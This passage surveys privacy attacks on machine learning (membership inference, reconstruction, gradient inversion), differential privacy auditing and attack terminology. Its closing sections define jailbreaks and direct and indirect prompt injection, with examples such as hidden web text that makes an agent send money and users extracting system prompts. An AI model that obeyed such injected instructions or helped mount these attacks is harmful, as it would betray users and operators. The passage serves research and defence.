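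Wen and colleagues describe their definition as the first rigorous one. They cite a paper by Salem and colleagues, which had included a reconstruction game two years earlier, as an example of reconstructing a single missing record. They say their framework can describe this as an attack with low coverage, where coverage is the share of training records that are the closest match to at least one reconstructed record. Perfectly recovering one image from a training set of 20,000 would give a coverage of only 0.005%, but it might still seriously harm the person in the image.

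Coverage also has to be read together with a measure of quality. In one test on 1,000 photographs of faces, an attack called MI-Face had a coverage of 100% because every photograph was the closest match to at least one of the attack's images. But those images had a structural similarity of only 0.014 to the originals, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The definition of exact reconstruction also mistakenly requires every metric to equal zero. This works for distance, but a perfect attack has a coverage of 1.

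The more important difference from a game is that Wen and colleagues' definition has no baseline. Someone who knows that the training set contains faces can produce plausible faces without the model, and a game would measure how much using the model improves on that. But they studied images, where "close enough" is hard to define, and their metrics let them compare ten attacks that earlier papers had scored in different ways.

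### What the games leave out

The membership game doesn't limit the adversary's computing time. The strongest membership attacks train "shadow" models that imitate the target, some on data that includes the record and some on data that doesn't. Du and colleagues describe a standard recipe with 128 models of each type. An attack that needs 256 training runs and one that needs a single query get the same score if they are right equally often. The game could include a limit, but whoever set it would have to decide how much computing time a realistic attacker has.

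Running the game can also take the defender a lot of computation, since each round may need a newly trained model. If an attacker wins 70 of 100 rounds, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points, and cutting it to one point takes about 8,000 rounds. In a blog post about synthetic data, Damien Desfontaines calls this computational burden the one shortcoming of an otherwise attractive test, and notes that researchers have since found more efficient methods. The test is attractive partly because the success rate gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. A true success rate of 70% in the differential privacy game shows that $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ when $\delta=0$.

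The attacker's assumed knowledge may also be implausible. Hardly anyone who attacks a hospital's model already has the records of every patient but one. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, argue that a worst-case guarantee may be stronger than an application needs, because real attackers may know less and the data may be easier to protect.

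Assuming a strong attacker is still useful for proofs, since a defence that stops an attacker with more knowledge also stops one with less. But this holds only if the game includes all the relevant knowledge. Balle and colleagues proved that the chance of reconstructing a record is at most $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\kappa$ is the chance that the best blind guess is correct. For a random four-digit PIN, $\kappa$ is 1 in 10,000, so even with $\varepsilon=5$ the attacker succeeds at most 1.5% of the time. If the attacker already knows two of the digits, $\kappa$ rises to 1 in 100, and with the same $\varepsilon$ the formula gives a limit above 100%.

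Guerra-Balboa and colleagues showed that this is a practical problem. The published limits assume that the attacker knows nothing about the particular target, but real attackers often know something, for instance from social media. When the researchers gave attackers such information, the measured success rates exceeded the limits.

They also objected to using the raw success rate, because an attacker who already knows the whole record can "reconstruct" it every time without looking at the model. Their replacement, reconstruction advantage, corrects for this in much the same way as Yeom and colleagues did for attributes, and it allows for partial knowledge of the target. With it, they could guarantee the same protection with substantially less added noise.

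In attribute inference, the baseline can matter a lot on real data. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attacks on models to imputation, the common statistical practice of filling in missing values from other data. Earlier attacks revealed no more than an attacker with the same background data could work out without the model. The paper's new white-box attack did identify some people whom imputation missed. Training with differential privacy didn't remove this risk, probably because much of the information was about the population rather than individual records.

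Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose one attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and never labels anyone else a member. A second attack labels 50.5% of members and 49.5% of fresh records as members. Both have an advantage of 0.01, but only the first exposes anybody. Du and colleagues make a related criticism, that the old game doesn't match how researchers now evaluate attacks, often by counting how many members an attack finds while producing very few false positives.

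The fair coin is also misleading because it makes members and fresh records equally likely. In the earlier example, the adversary said "member" for 70% of members and 40% of fresh records, so about 64% of its "member" guesses were right. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, fewer than 2% would be right.

The games don't measure how much harm a correct guess causes. Being in the training data of a model for diabetes patients reveals a diagnosis, while being in a national census reveals almost nothing, because nearly everyone is in it. Attribute inference is the more relevant game for the census. Someone has to choose the game before analyzing an attack, and an advantage of 0.15 for guessing a person's postcode is less worrying than the same advantage for guessing an HIV diagnosis.

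### Games in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have changed the games to answer some of these objections. *Lost in the Averages*, in the International Workshop on Data Privacy Management's *DPM 2025 Pre-proceedings*, concerns the risk to one chosen record. The usual game redraws the other records in each round, which averages the risk over many possible datasets, but a company about to release a model needs to know the risk in the dataset it actually used. The paper therefore keeps the rest of the data fixed and trains with or without the chosen record. Researchers had previously used this procedure only to check differential privacy guarantees.

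In Du and colleagues' game, the adversary receives a set of records instead of a single record and returns those it believes are members. The game also specifies whether the adversary may train shadow models after seeing the records or only before, which earlier versions left open. Using a set led to a new attack, in which the adversary decides the easy cases first and uses them to settle the harder ones. For example, if two photographs are nearly identical and one was in the training data, the model will do well on both. In the single-record game, the adversary never sees the second photograph, so it can't use this connection.

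*A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) uses a game to evaluate machine unlearning. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular records from a trained model, for example after a person asks a company to delete their data. Simply running a membership attack on the deleted records can give a misleading score. Tu and colleagues designed their game so that the adversary scores exactly zero against a model retrained from scratch without those records. Any score above zero then measures the influence that the unlearning method failed to remove.

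These papers show that games are now a common tool for studying privacy in machine learning, but they are weak evidence that the SoK paper made games common. Du and colleagues present their game as a replacement for the games in Yeom and colleagues' paper and a 2021 paper. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues adapt their definition of attribute advantage from Yeom and colleagues too. Suri and Evans modelled their property game on the 2018 membership game a year before the SoK paper appeared.

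## How SoK papers audited privacy attack experiments

The membership game is a fair test only if the members and non-members come from the same population. Researchers who attack large language models can rarely ensure this because they didn't choose the training data. SoK authors therefore re-examined published privacy attacks to find out how much of their success came from the model and how much from the experimental setup.

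### Average success and confident success

Most membership attacks give each record a score, and the attacker labels every record above some threshold a member. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. The AUC equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

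Suppose two attackers each examine 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attacker A gives a high score to 800 members and 400 non-members, and a low score to everyone else. The AUC is

$$0.8\times0.6+\tfrac12\,(0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6)=0.70$$

Attacker B gives 100 members the same high score and everyone else the same low score, for an AUC of 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.55. A's AUC is much higher, but a third of the people A labels as members are not members, and A can't tell which ones. B is right about all 100.

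Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022) that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Attack B scores 10% on this measure, while attack A scores 0.2% because it can reach such a low false-positive rate only by picking a few of the high-scoring records at random. Real attacks differ in the same way. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on image classifiers both had an AUC of about 0.81 on CIFAR-10, but one failed at low false-positive rates.

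Even at a low FPR, most of an attack's accusations can be wrong if few candidates are members. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) discusses a version of precision, the share of accusations that are correct, that accounts for how rare members are. With a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1%, this precision is 99% when half the candidates are members, but 9% when one in 1,000 is.

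### Members and non-members from different years

To test an attack on a language model, a researcher needs texts from its training data (members) and texts from outside it (non-members). Companies often keep the training data secret, and even those that publish it seldom set aside a matching collection of unused text. So researchers assemble both groups afterwards. The popular test set WikiMIA uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. A model that finished training between those dates was probably trained on the old pages and cannot have been trained on the new ones.

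But the new pages also mention later dates, other people and different topics. A bag-of-words classifier can detect these differences by counting the words in each text, ignoring their order, and learning which are more common among members. It never queries the language model, so it can't detect what the model has memorised. If it can tell members from non-members, an attack on the model may also be succeeding because of these differences in wording.

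Matthieu Meeus and colleagues applied this check in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)*, a 2025 SoK paper at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. They reviewed attacks against language models, then ran a bag-of-words classifier on six of the datasets used to evaluate them. The classifier found strong differences between members and non-members in every dataset that researchers had assembled after the models were trained. High attack scores on those datasets are therefore poor evidence that language models memorise much of their training text.

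Das, Zhang and Tramèr reached a similar finding at the same time in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), which is not an SoK paper. On eight datasets, they compared the best published attacks with their own classifiers, which had no access to the model.

| Test set | Measure | Best attack on the model | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
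| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these classifiers were even simpler than a bag of words. On WikiMIA, a rule that looked only at the dates in each text found 52.3% of members at a 5% FPR, which beat the best attack. On the test set that used all earlier arXiv papers as members, Das and colleagues labelled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule found 10.6% of members with no false positives. On BookMIA, the classifier might have been recognising particular authors, so they repeated the test with no author appearing in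 both the training and test data. The AUC fell to 0.803, still far above chance.

The comparison somewhat favours the bag-of-words classifiers, because they were trained on labelled members and non-members, which many attacks don't use. On three of the test sets, their advantage was also less than a percentage point. But even a classifier that only matches an attack casts doubt on the attack's result. If a classifier can reach an AUC of 0.80 without the model, an attack that reaches 0.80 with it may have learned nothing from the model, and these test sets can't show whether it learned anything.

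LAION-MI's members and non-members differed even though its creators had tried to prevent this. To get non-members, they translated captions from other languages into English and kept those that were hard to tell from members on average. A few unusual characters still appeared far more often among the members. Matching the averages does little to ensure a reliable TPR at 1% FPR or similar measure, which depends on the extremes.

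Filtering can bias even a random split. The developers of the Pile, a public collection of training text, set aside a random part for validation. Another team then removed validation texts that overlapped with the training part, so that no "non-member" would be a near-copy of a member. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that Meeus and colleagues' classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some splits filtered this way. The filter removes non-members that share many phrases with the training data, so the remaining ones are unusual. Removing duplicates can also distort the comparison. If both copies of a rare document fall in the training part, only one remains, but if both fall in the validation part, both remain, because the filter compares validation texts only with training texts.

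### Proposed repairs

Meeus and colleagues proposed several ways to run a sounder experiment:

- Test on models whose developers divided the data at random before training. This is the cleanest design, but few developers do it.
- Insert random, unique sequences into the training data, and use sequences from the same generator as non-members. The test is fair, though a model may memorise artificial sequences differently from ordinary text.
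- Fine-tune an existing model on a random half of a dataset. This is cheap, but it measures what the model memorises in fine-tuning, not in its original training.
- Control for the differences after the fact, for example by comparing texts from just before and just after the date when the training data ends.

Only the after-the-fact controls can be used on a finished model whose developers kept no random split, and they are also the least reliable. Meeus and colleagues tried one on arXiv papers, with papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. Their best attack found 2.5% of members at a 1% FPR, close to the 1% expected from guessing. Das and colleagues then found 2.7% with a short list of words such as "pre-registered". The vocabulary had changed within a month. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4",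 the name of a model released that month, or a formatting term from a computer vision conference with a deadline on March 8.

### What random assignment found

Meeus and two other SoK authors took part in a much larger experiment, reported in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). The team trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters, on random halves of web text collections. Each text was a member for some models and a non-member for others, so its wording alone could not reveal whether a given model had trained on it. They used LiRA, a strong attack by Carlini and colleagues, with 128 shadow models, also called reference models.

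The attack worked, but not very well. After one pass through the usual amount of training data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model gave 0.553. More passes made a bigger difference, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether an attacker who could recognise a training text could make the model reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores, 713 were in the training data. But even the easiest of these would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

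Most researchers cannot train thousands of models. Wang and colleagues instead took a model partway through its training, using the texts it had already processed as members and later texts from the same shuffled sequence as non-members. Classifiers without access to the model scored between 0.490 and 0.505, close to chance, as they should. Six published attacks on five sizes of the open model Pythia scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. None of these attacks used reference models trained on other data, which probably explains most of the difference from LiRA.

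Researchers can match members to non-members instead of assigning texts at random, with some risk. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) chose members from the published training data of OLMo 2, an open language model, to resemble the non-members in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. A bag-of-words classifier averaged an AUC of 0.50, which is chance, while the best attacks averaged 0.68. This gap suggests memorisation but does not establish it, because texts with similar vocabulary can still differ in how easy they are to predict, and most of these attacks measure predictability. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 by which the best attacks beat chance.

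Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, removed this doubt for one model. They matched documents into 7,814 pairs with the same source and similar length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair by coin flip. They then re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's official training with the chosen documents inserted. The official model, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, served as a nearly perfect reference.

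For documents inserted once, the main attack with this reference model had an AUC of 0.767 but found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If one candidate in 500 were a member, fewer than 1% of the documents flagged at that rate would be members. No attack without a reference model exceeded an AUC of 0.566. A real attacker would not have this exact reference model, but one trained on the same data in another order worked almost as well, with an AUC of 0.745.

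Groups of documents were much easier to detect than single ones. Thirteen pairs were enough to detect, with 80% probability, that the model had trained on the inserted half. But the test needs comparable documents that the model was not trained on. Training on arXiv papers also made the model better at predicting other arXiv papers, and this general gain (0.042 per token on a logarithmic scale) was larger than the extra gain for the papers in the training data (0.023). When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers outside the training data with posts from the question site Stack Exchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A publisher who made a similar comparison could confidently but wrongly accuse a company of training on its documents.

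Some individual documents are vulnerable to the attack. With a threshold set for Stack Exchange posts alone, the attack detected 52% of those inserted once, and it detected 79% of arXiv papers inserted eight times. The 79% is a rough estimate because, with only about 100 pairs for each number of copies, a single non-member's score determined the threshold.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) still uses WikiMIA, one of the flawed test sets, alongside a test set whose members and non-members differ less.

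### Two audits of gradient inversion

In gradient inversion, a curious server in federated learning tries to rebuild a device's private data from its update. The server usually starts with random images $x'$ and labels $y'$, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until this matches the gradient $g$ that the device sent:

$$\min_{x',\,y'}\ \text{Dist}\big(\nabla\ell(x',y'),\,g\big)+\alpha R(x')$$

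Here $\ell$ is the model's training loss, and $R$ penalises images that look unnatural, with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the penalty.

The two SoK papers on gradient inversion attacks that USENIX Security published in August 2025 disagree about how serious the attacks are. *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, calls them one of the most critical threats to federated learning. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, by Jiacheng Du, Jiahui Hu and colleagues, concludes that they are "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible".

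Each paper classifies attackers differently. Carletti and colleagues reviewed 107 publications and distinguished eight threat models, mainly by whether the server only analyses updates or also interferes with training, and by what other data it has. Du, Hu and colleagues ranked assumptions about the attacker from level 0 to level 5 by how easily a real server could meet them. Level 0 covers what every server knows, such as the model and the update. At level 2 the server also has data similar to the victim's, at level 3 it also knows the device's training settings, and at level 5 it tampers with the model.

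Both papers agree that a passive server does best when the device trains on a very small batch and sends the gradient from a single step. They also found that success depends heavily on the network's design and how far training has progressed. According to both, a server is unlikely to often have data close enough to the victim's to train a good image generator.

Du, Hu and colleagues measured these limits. They scored the rebuilt images with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. On four small CIFAR-10 images, a standard attack scored 0.019 after one training step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. Devices in working systems usually take many steps before sending anything. The attacks worked well on batches of fewer than about 30 images at resolutions below 64 by 64 pixels, and mostly in the early rounds of training. On larger photographs,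 they could recover the outline of a clock but not the time it showed.

The paper also includes a theorem that different batches can produce the same gradient if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters. This explains little of the observed failure. ResNet-18, the network in most of the tests, has about 11 million parameters, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the theorem applies only to batches of more than roughly 3,600 images. Even then, the other batches might look like noise, and an attacker who expects photographs could rule them out. Du, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the practical limit is much lower than the theoretical one.

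The papers disagree most sharply about servers that tamper with the model. Such a server can alter the network so that one person's data dominates the update, then solve for that data directly. Du, Hu and colleagues considered this unrealistic because the devices could easily notice the changes, and left it out of their experiments. Their verdict of "limited threats" therefore covers only passive servers, and they tested only images. Carletti and colleagues found that newer attacks use changes that are hard to detect, which makes the threat more practical. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reached the same conclusion as Du, Hu and colleagues about detection, and also found passive attacks the most practical despite their weak results.

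The papers also differ on how to measure harm. Carletti and colleagues warn that ordinary measures of image similarity often underestimate the privacy risk of an approximate reconstruction. A blurred face may score as far from the original but still be recognisable to a friend. If so, a fixed cut-off at 0.1 would count some real leaks as failed attacks. The clock images show that the opposite can also happen, when a picture looks roughly right but lacks the detail that mattered.

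Du, Hu and colleagues found that simple processing of the update usually stopped the attacks. Rounding each number to two bits protected one system and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. But they generally accepted losses of up to 30%, a limit most companies would reject. Carletti and colleagues caution that altering updates on the device may make the model much less useful.

Later work has weakened some of the limits. According to *No More Guessing* (2026), newer attacks that combine several rounds of updates still get much worse on ImageNet, but only above 256 images per batch. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack in which a participant, not the server, recovered sentences word for word from a single combined update. Carletti and colleagues had noted that the literature mostly treats the server as the attacker, and Du,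 Hu and colleagues had judged the threat to language models limited.

### Efficient, end-to-end and tight audits

Researchers also use privacy attacks to check proofs. The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which limits how much each record can affect a training step and then adds random noise. A proof gives the value of $\varepsilon$, but it applies only if the program does what the proof assumes. Auditors test this by attacking the model, since the attack's success sets a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. *UniAud* (2025) states the limit in terms of the two rates, which for $\delta=0$ gives

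$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a company claims that $\varepsilon=1$. An attack with a 5% FPR can then find at most 13.6% of members. If an auditor finds 30% at the same FPR, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 1.8 and the claim is false, provided the auditor tested enough records to rule out luck. If the auditor finds 10%, the lower limit on $\varepsilon$ is 0.69. The claim may be correct, or the attack may have been too weak to expose an error.

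Low false-positive rates matter here as well. Attacker A, with the AUC of 0.70, shows only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.69. Attacker B identifies 10% of members with very few false positives, and if its FPR were 0.1%, the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ would be 4.6.

Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues reviewed research on auditing differential privacy (DP) in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, an SoK paper at SaTML 2026. They organised audits by threat model, attack and method of calculation, and judged them by whether they were efficient, end-to-end and tight.

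The obvious way to audit privacy is to train hundreds of models with and without one record. Another method takes less computation. It creates many test records, called canaries, randomly includes or leaves out each one, and attacks them all after a single training run. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports better lower limits from 100 canaries than competing methods got from nearly 2,500. In *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025), the auditor tests the privacy claim continually during training and can find a violation before the run ends.

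A tight audit produces a lower limit close to the proven value, leaving little room for an undetected error. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) gives a difference of up to 30% as an example of nearly tight, which the lower limit of 0.69 for a claim of 1 would just miss. Researchers first got this close by assuming an unusually strong attacker, who can choose a canary's gradient directly. Later audits got this close with an attacker who sees only the finished model, and one of them used an ordinary planted image. These results weaken the hope that DP-SGD is much more private in practice than its proofs guarantee. Those guarantees also reduce accuracy. With a proven $\varepsilon$ of about 1, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a 2022 summary was only 60%, compared with over 99% without privacy.

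An end-to-end audit tests the whole system, from the records that go in to the model that comes out. This is hard to combine with the other two aims. *Let's Ask Gauss* and *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* both give the auditor access to gradients during training, which strengthens the attack and reduces the compute the audit needs. Such an audit can detect that an engineer doubled the number of training steps without adjusting the noise. But if the auditor inserts a canary's gradient directly, the canary never passes through the code that loads the data, so the audit could miss a bug there that feeds in every patient's record twice.

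## Whether SoK papers created a shared vocabulary

Two researchers can both call an attack "black-box" while assuming quite different levels of attacker access, as the re-tests of adversarial example attacks showed. An SoK paper deserves full credit for a shared term if it used the term first, both security and machine learning researchers then adopted it, and they mean the same thing by it. An SoK paper that didn't use the term first may still have helped, for instance by choosing one of several competing names and defining it well.

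The table gives results for four sets of terms. The most likely SoK source for the first three is the 2018 threat model by Papernot and colleagues, and for the fourth, membership inference, it is the 2023 paper on privacy games.

| Terms | First used in an SoK paper? | Taken up by both communities? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, poisoning | no | poisoning yes, evasion partly | mostly |
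| White-box, black-box | no | yes | no |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | no | partly ("privacy" often replaces "confidentiality") | no |
| Membership inference | no | yes | nearly |

### Evasion and poisoning

The terms "evasion" and "poisoning" largely replaced Barreno and colleagues' "exploratory" and "causative". By 2017, Biggio and Roli were describing the newer terms as more common. Biggio and others had used "poisoning" in the title of a 2012 ICML paper and "evasion" in the title of a 2013 paper.

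In their 2016 SoK preprint, Papernot and colleagues used "poisoning attack", which they credited to earlier work, but kept "exploratory" for attacks on a trained model. They also proposed the name "logic corruption" for tampering with the learning algorithm. That term did not become standard in the 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which has no category by that name and covers the same kind of attack under "source code control".

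"Poisoning" caught on among machine learning researchers, but "evasion" did so less because many of them write about "adversarial examples" instead. The two terms don't cover quite the same things. Szegedy and colleagues used "adversarial example" to mean an image with a very small change, while Vassilev and colleagues count much cruder tricks as evasion, including disguises worn to fool face recognition. The face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

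Even where the definitions agree, people can apply them wrongly. Vassilev and colleagues list Kearns and Li's 1988 work as an early instance of evasion. But the adversary in that work tampers with training examples, which is why Papernot and colleagues discussed it under poisoning. This is probably a slip rather than a disagreement, since Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack during training.

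Biggio and Roli also recorded confusion over the phrase "adversarial training examples", which some researchers had started to use for poisoned data. The phrase is easy to mistake for adversarial training, a defence against evasion.

### White-box and black-box

Software testers used "white-box" and "black-box" long before anyone attacked a neural network, so SoK papers did not invent the terms. Papernot and colleagues did not settle what they mean for machine learning either. Their definition of "white-box" is much looser than that of Biggio and Roli, who, like Vassilev and colleagues, require full knowledge of the system, including the training data.

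They then depart from this definition in their chapter on generative AI. They define an attacker who knows a model's parameters but not its training data as gray-box, yet they write in this chapter that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give attackers "ready white-box access". They note elsewhere that few developers of such large models publish key details about their training data, so an attacker who downloads one would usually be gray-box under their own definition.

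The spam filter attacks raise a similar problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the training data and the model. In Nelson and colleagues' threat model, however, the dictionary attacker may know little more than the victim's language. The attack mostly requires a dictionary, but a reader who relied on the white-box label would conclude that it requires inside knowledge.

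Nearly everyone in both communities uses "white-box" and "black-box", but the terms fail the third test badly. Their popularity may even worsen the problem, because readers who already know the words have little reason to look up the definitions.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Papernot and colleagues adopted this "classical" scheme from computer security and kept confidentiality separate from privacy. Vassilev and colleagues merged the two, explaining that researchers on attacks against machine learning have tended to use "privacy" for both, although "confidentiality" is more common in other cybersecurity taxonomies. Stealing a trading firm's model is therefore a privacy attack in their NIST taxonomy, even if it reveals nothing about any person.

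The terms integrity and availability are still used, but the boundary between them has moved. Biggio and others flipped training labels to ruin a classifier. The 2016 preprint by Papernot and colleagues classifies this as an attack on integrity, while the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies it as an attack on availability, because it damages the model's performance on all inputs and not just on a few that the attacker chose. The NIST classification matches Biggio and Roli's definition of an integrity violation as one that leaves normal operation intact.

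Because of this difference, someone counting attacks by goal would find more attacks on integrity by following Papernot and colleagues than by following Vassilev and colleagues, even in the same set of papers.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is the most successful of these terms, though it didn't start in an SoK paper either. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to 2008 work by Nils Homer and others on whether a person's DNA was present in a mixture. They report that such attacks were called "tracing attacks" when the target was genetic statistics, and that "membership inference" became the usual term when the target was a machine learning model. Papernot and colleagues still wrote of a "membership test" in 2016.

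The core meaning is the same in both communities, apart from details such as whether a "fresh" record may also be in the training set. Vassilev and colleagues cite three works for the formal definition, the latest of which is the SoK paper by Salem and colleagues. That paper is the only one they cite for how membership, attribute and property inference relate to one another. Describing these relations contributes to the vocabulary, since knowing that protection against one attack also protects against another is more useful than having a name for each.

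The neighbouring terms are less settled. Vassilev and colleagues define attribute inference in one place as learning sensitive attributes of training records, but elsewhere describe it as extracting a sensitive attribute "of the training set", which sounds like property inference. Suri and Evans had warned about this confusion three years earlier.

Usage of "data reconstruction" has even become less consistent. Vassilev and colleagues give the official definition, which is recovering an individual's data. Later in 2025, Wen and colleagues' SoK paper reserved the term for recovering the entire training set.

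### What NIST took from SoK papers and surveys

An official taxonomy is probably the best way to establish common terms, because other standards bodies and companies can copy it. Vassilev and colleagues want both machine learning and cybersecurity specialists to use their terms, and intend them to inform later standards, though use is voluntary. In slides for a talk, Vassilev called the taxonomy "a foundational standard" that NIST maintains annually, but the slides list only two editions, for 2023 and 2025. Vassilev also asks in the slides whether any new terminology needs standardising.

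The NIST taxonomy cites Biggio and Roli's survey and a research paper by Octavian Suciu and others for earlier ways of classifying attacks. It also takes its account of gray-box attackers from the Suciu paper, and it bases its classification of poisoning on the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. None of these is an SoK paper. Alina Oprea helped write both *Wild Patterns Reloaded* and the taxonomy, so at least some of the terms may have spread because the same people used them in more than one publication.

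The taxonomy does cite SoK papers on more specialised subjects, including Salem and colleagues on privacy attacks and Li, Xie and Li for their classification of methods that certify robustness. In both cases, it relies on the SoK paper for how the subject is organised, not for the basic names of attacks.

Vassilev and colleagues also gave each attack an identification number, such as NISTAML.033 for membership inference. An engineer could use the number to report an attack to another company, even if the two companies call it by different names. But the numbering isn't consistent. Model poisoning has three numbers, depending on whether it harms availability, harms integrity or enters through a supplier, while prompt injection has one number that appears under four kinds of harm.

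"Targeted" also still has both meanings that Biggio and Roli had separated. In the section on evasion, an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, while in the section on poisoning, it is targeted if the attacker chooses which inputs the model gets wrong.

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues hope to establish "a common language", the same phrase Barreno and colleagues used for their own taxonomy in 2010. They report that the two communities still use noticeably different terminology. NIST would have had less reason to address this problem if the SoK papers published in between had solved it.

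### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a knowledge base called ATLAS, which it modelled on ATT&CK, its catalogue of methods that intruders use against computer networks. Vassilev and colleagues take cases from ATLAS. In one, somebody caused a ransomware family to be misclassified by submitting many similar samples of it to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. This fits the usual definition of poisoning, which suggests that the term also applies outside the laboratory.

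The names of an attacker's tools can also be confusing in another case. Researchers trained their own model and used it to prepare an attack to get past an email filter made by the company Proofpoint. Papernot and colleagues call such a stand-in a "substitute" and mention "surrogate" and "auxiliary" as alternatives. Vassilev and colleagues use "substitute" and "surrogate" elsewhere but call the Proofpoint one a "shadow" model, although shadow models serve a different purpose in membership inference.

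### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

For language models, researchers haven't yet agreed on even the main categories. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks through text mainly by who the attacker is. They call it a direct prompting attack when the user attacks the system, and an indirect prompt injection when a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

Jailbreaks and direct prompt injections are both kinds of direct prompting attack. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around restrictions on a model's output. In a direct prompt injection, the system appends the user's instructions to more trusted ones, such as the developer's system prompt. Since most commercial chatbots have a system prompt, most jailbreaks of them would also be direct prompt injections. Vassilev and colleagues make the distinction even less clear by also listing jailbreaking as a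 technique for indirect prompt injection, although they define a jailbreak as a direct attack.

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) separate the terms differently, defining jailbreaking as bypassing a model's safety training and prompt injection as attacking through external data. They also classify every attack by its target, using categories adapted from STRIDE, an older scheme for listing threats to software. An attack that succeeds through harmful output is classified as bypassing safety, while one that requires the model to take an action, such as calling a tool, is classified as hijacking the system.

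The table applies both sets of definitions to four examples.

| Example | Vassilev and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon | jailbreak, usually also direct prompt injection | jailbreaking |
| A user tells a company's chatbot to ignore the developer's instructions | direct prompt injection | depends on what the user achieves |
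| A web page contains hidden text that makes an AI agent send money | indirect prompt injection | prompt injection |
| A user gets a chatbot to reveal its system prompt | prompt extraction | information disclosure |

The second example is the most troublesome. If a company asked two contractors to test its chatbot for "prompt injection", one might test what users can type and the other might test malicious web pages, and both could truthfully report that they had done the work.

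### An audit of 932 papers

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks also measured how researchers name attacks on language models. They took 932 papers, dated from 2023 to the first half of 2026, from a database run by Promptfoo, which makes testing tools, and used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks. After merging repeated mentions and alternative names, they had 2,521 distinct groups of attacks, which they sorted into a taxonomy of 507 types. The taxonomy excludes attacks on training, so the audit can't show whether researchers name poisoning attacks more consistently.

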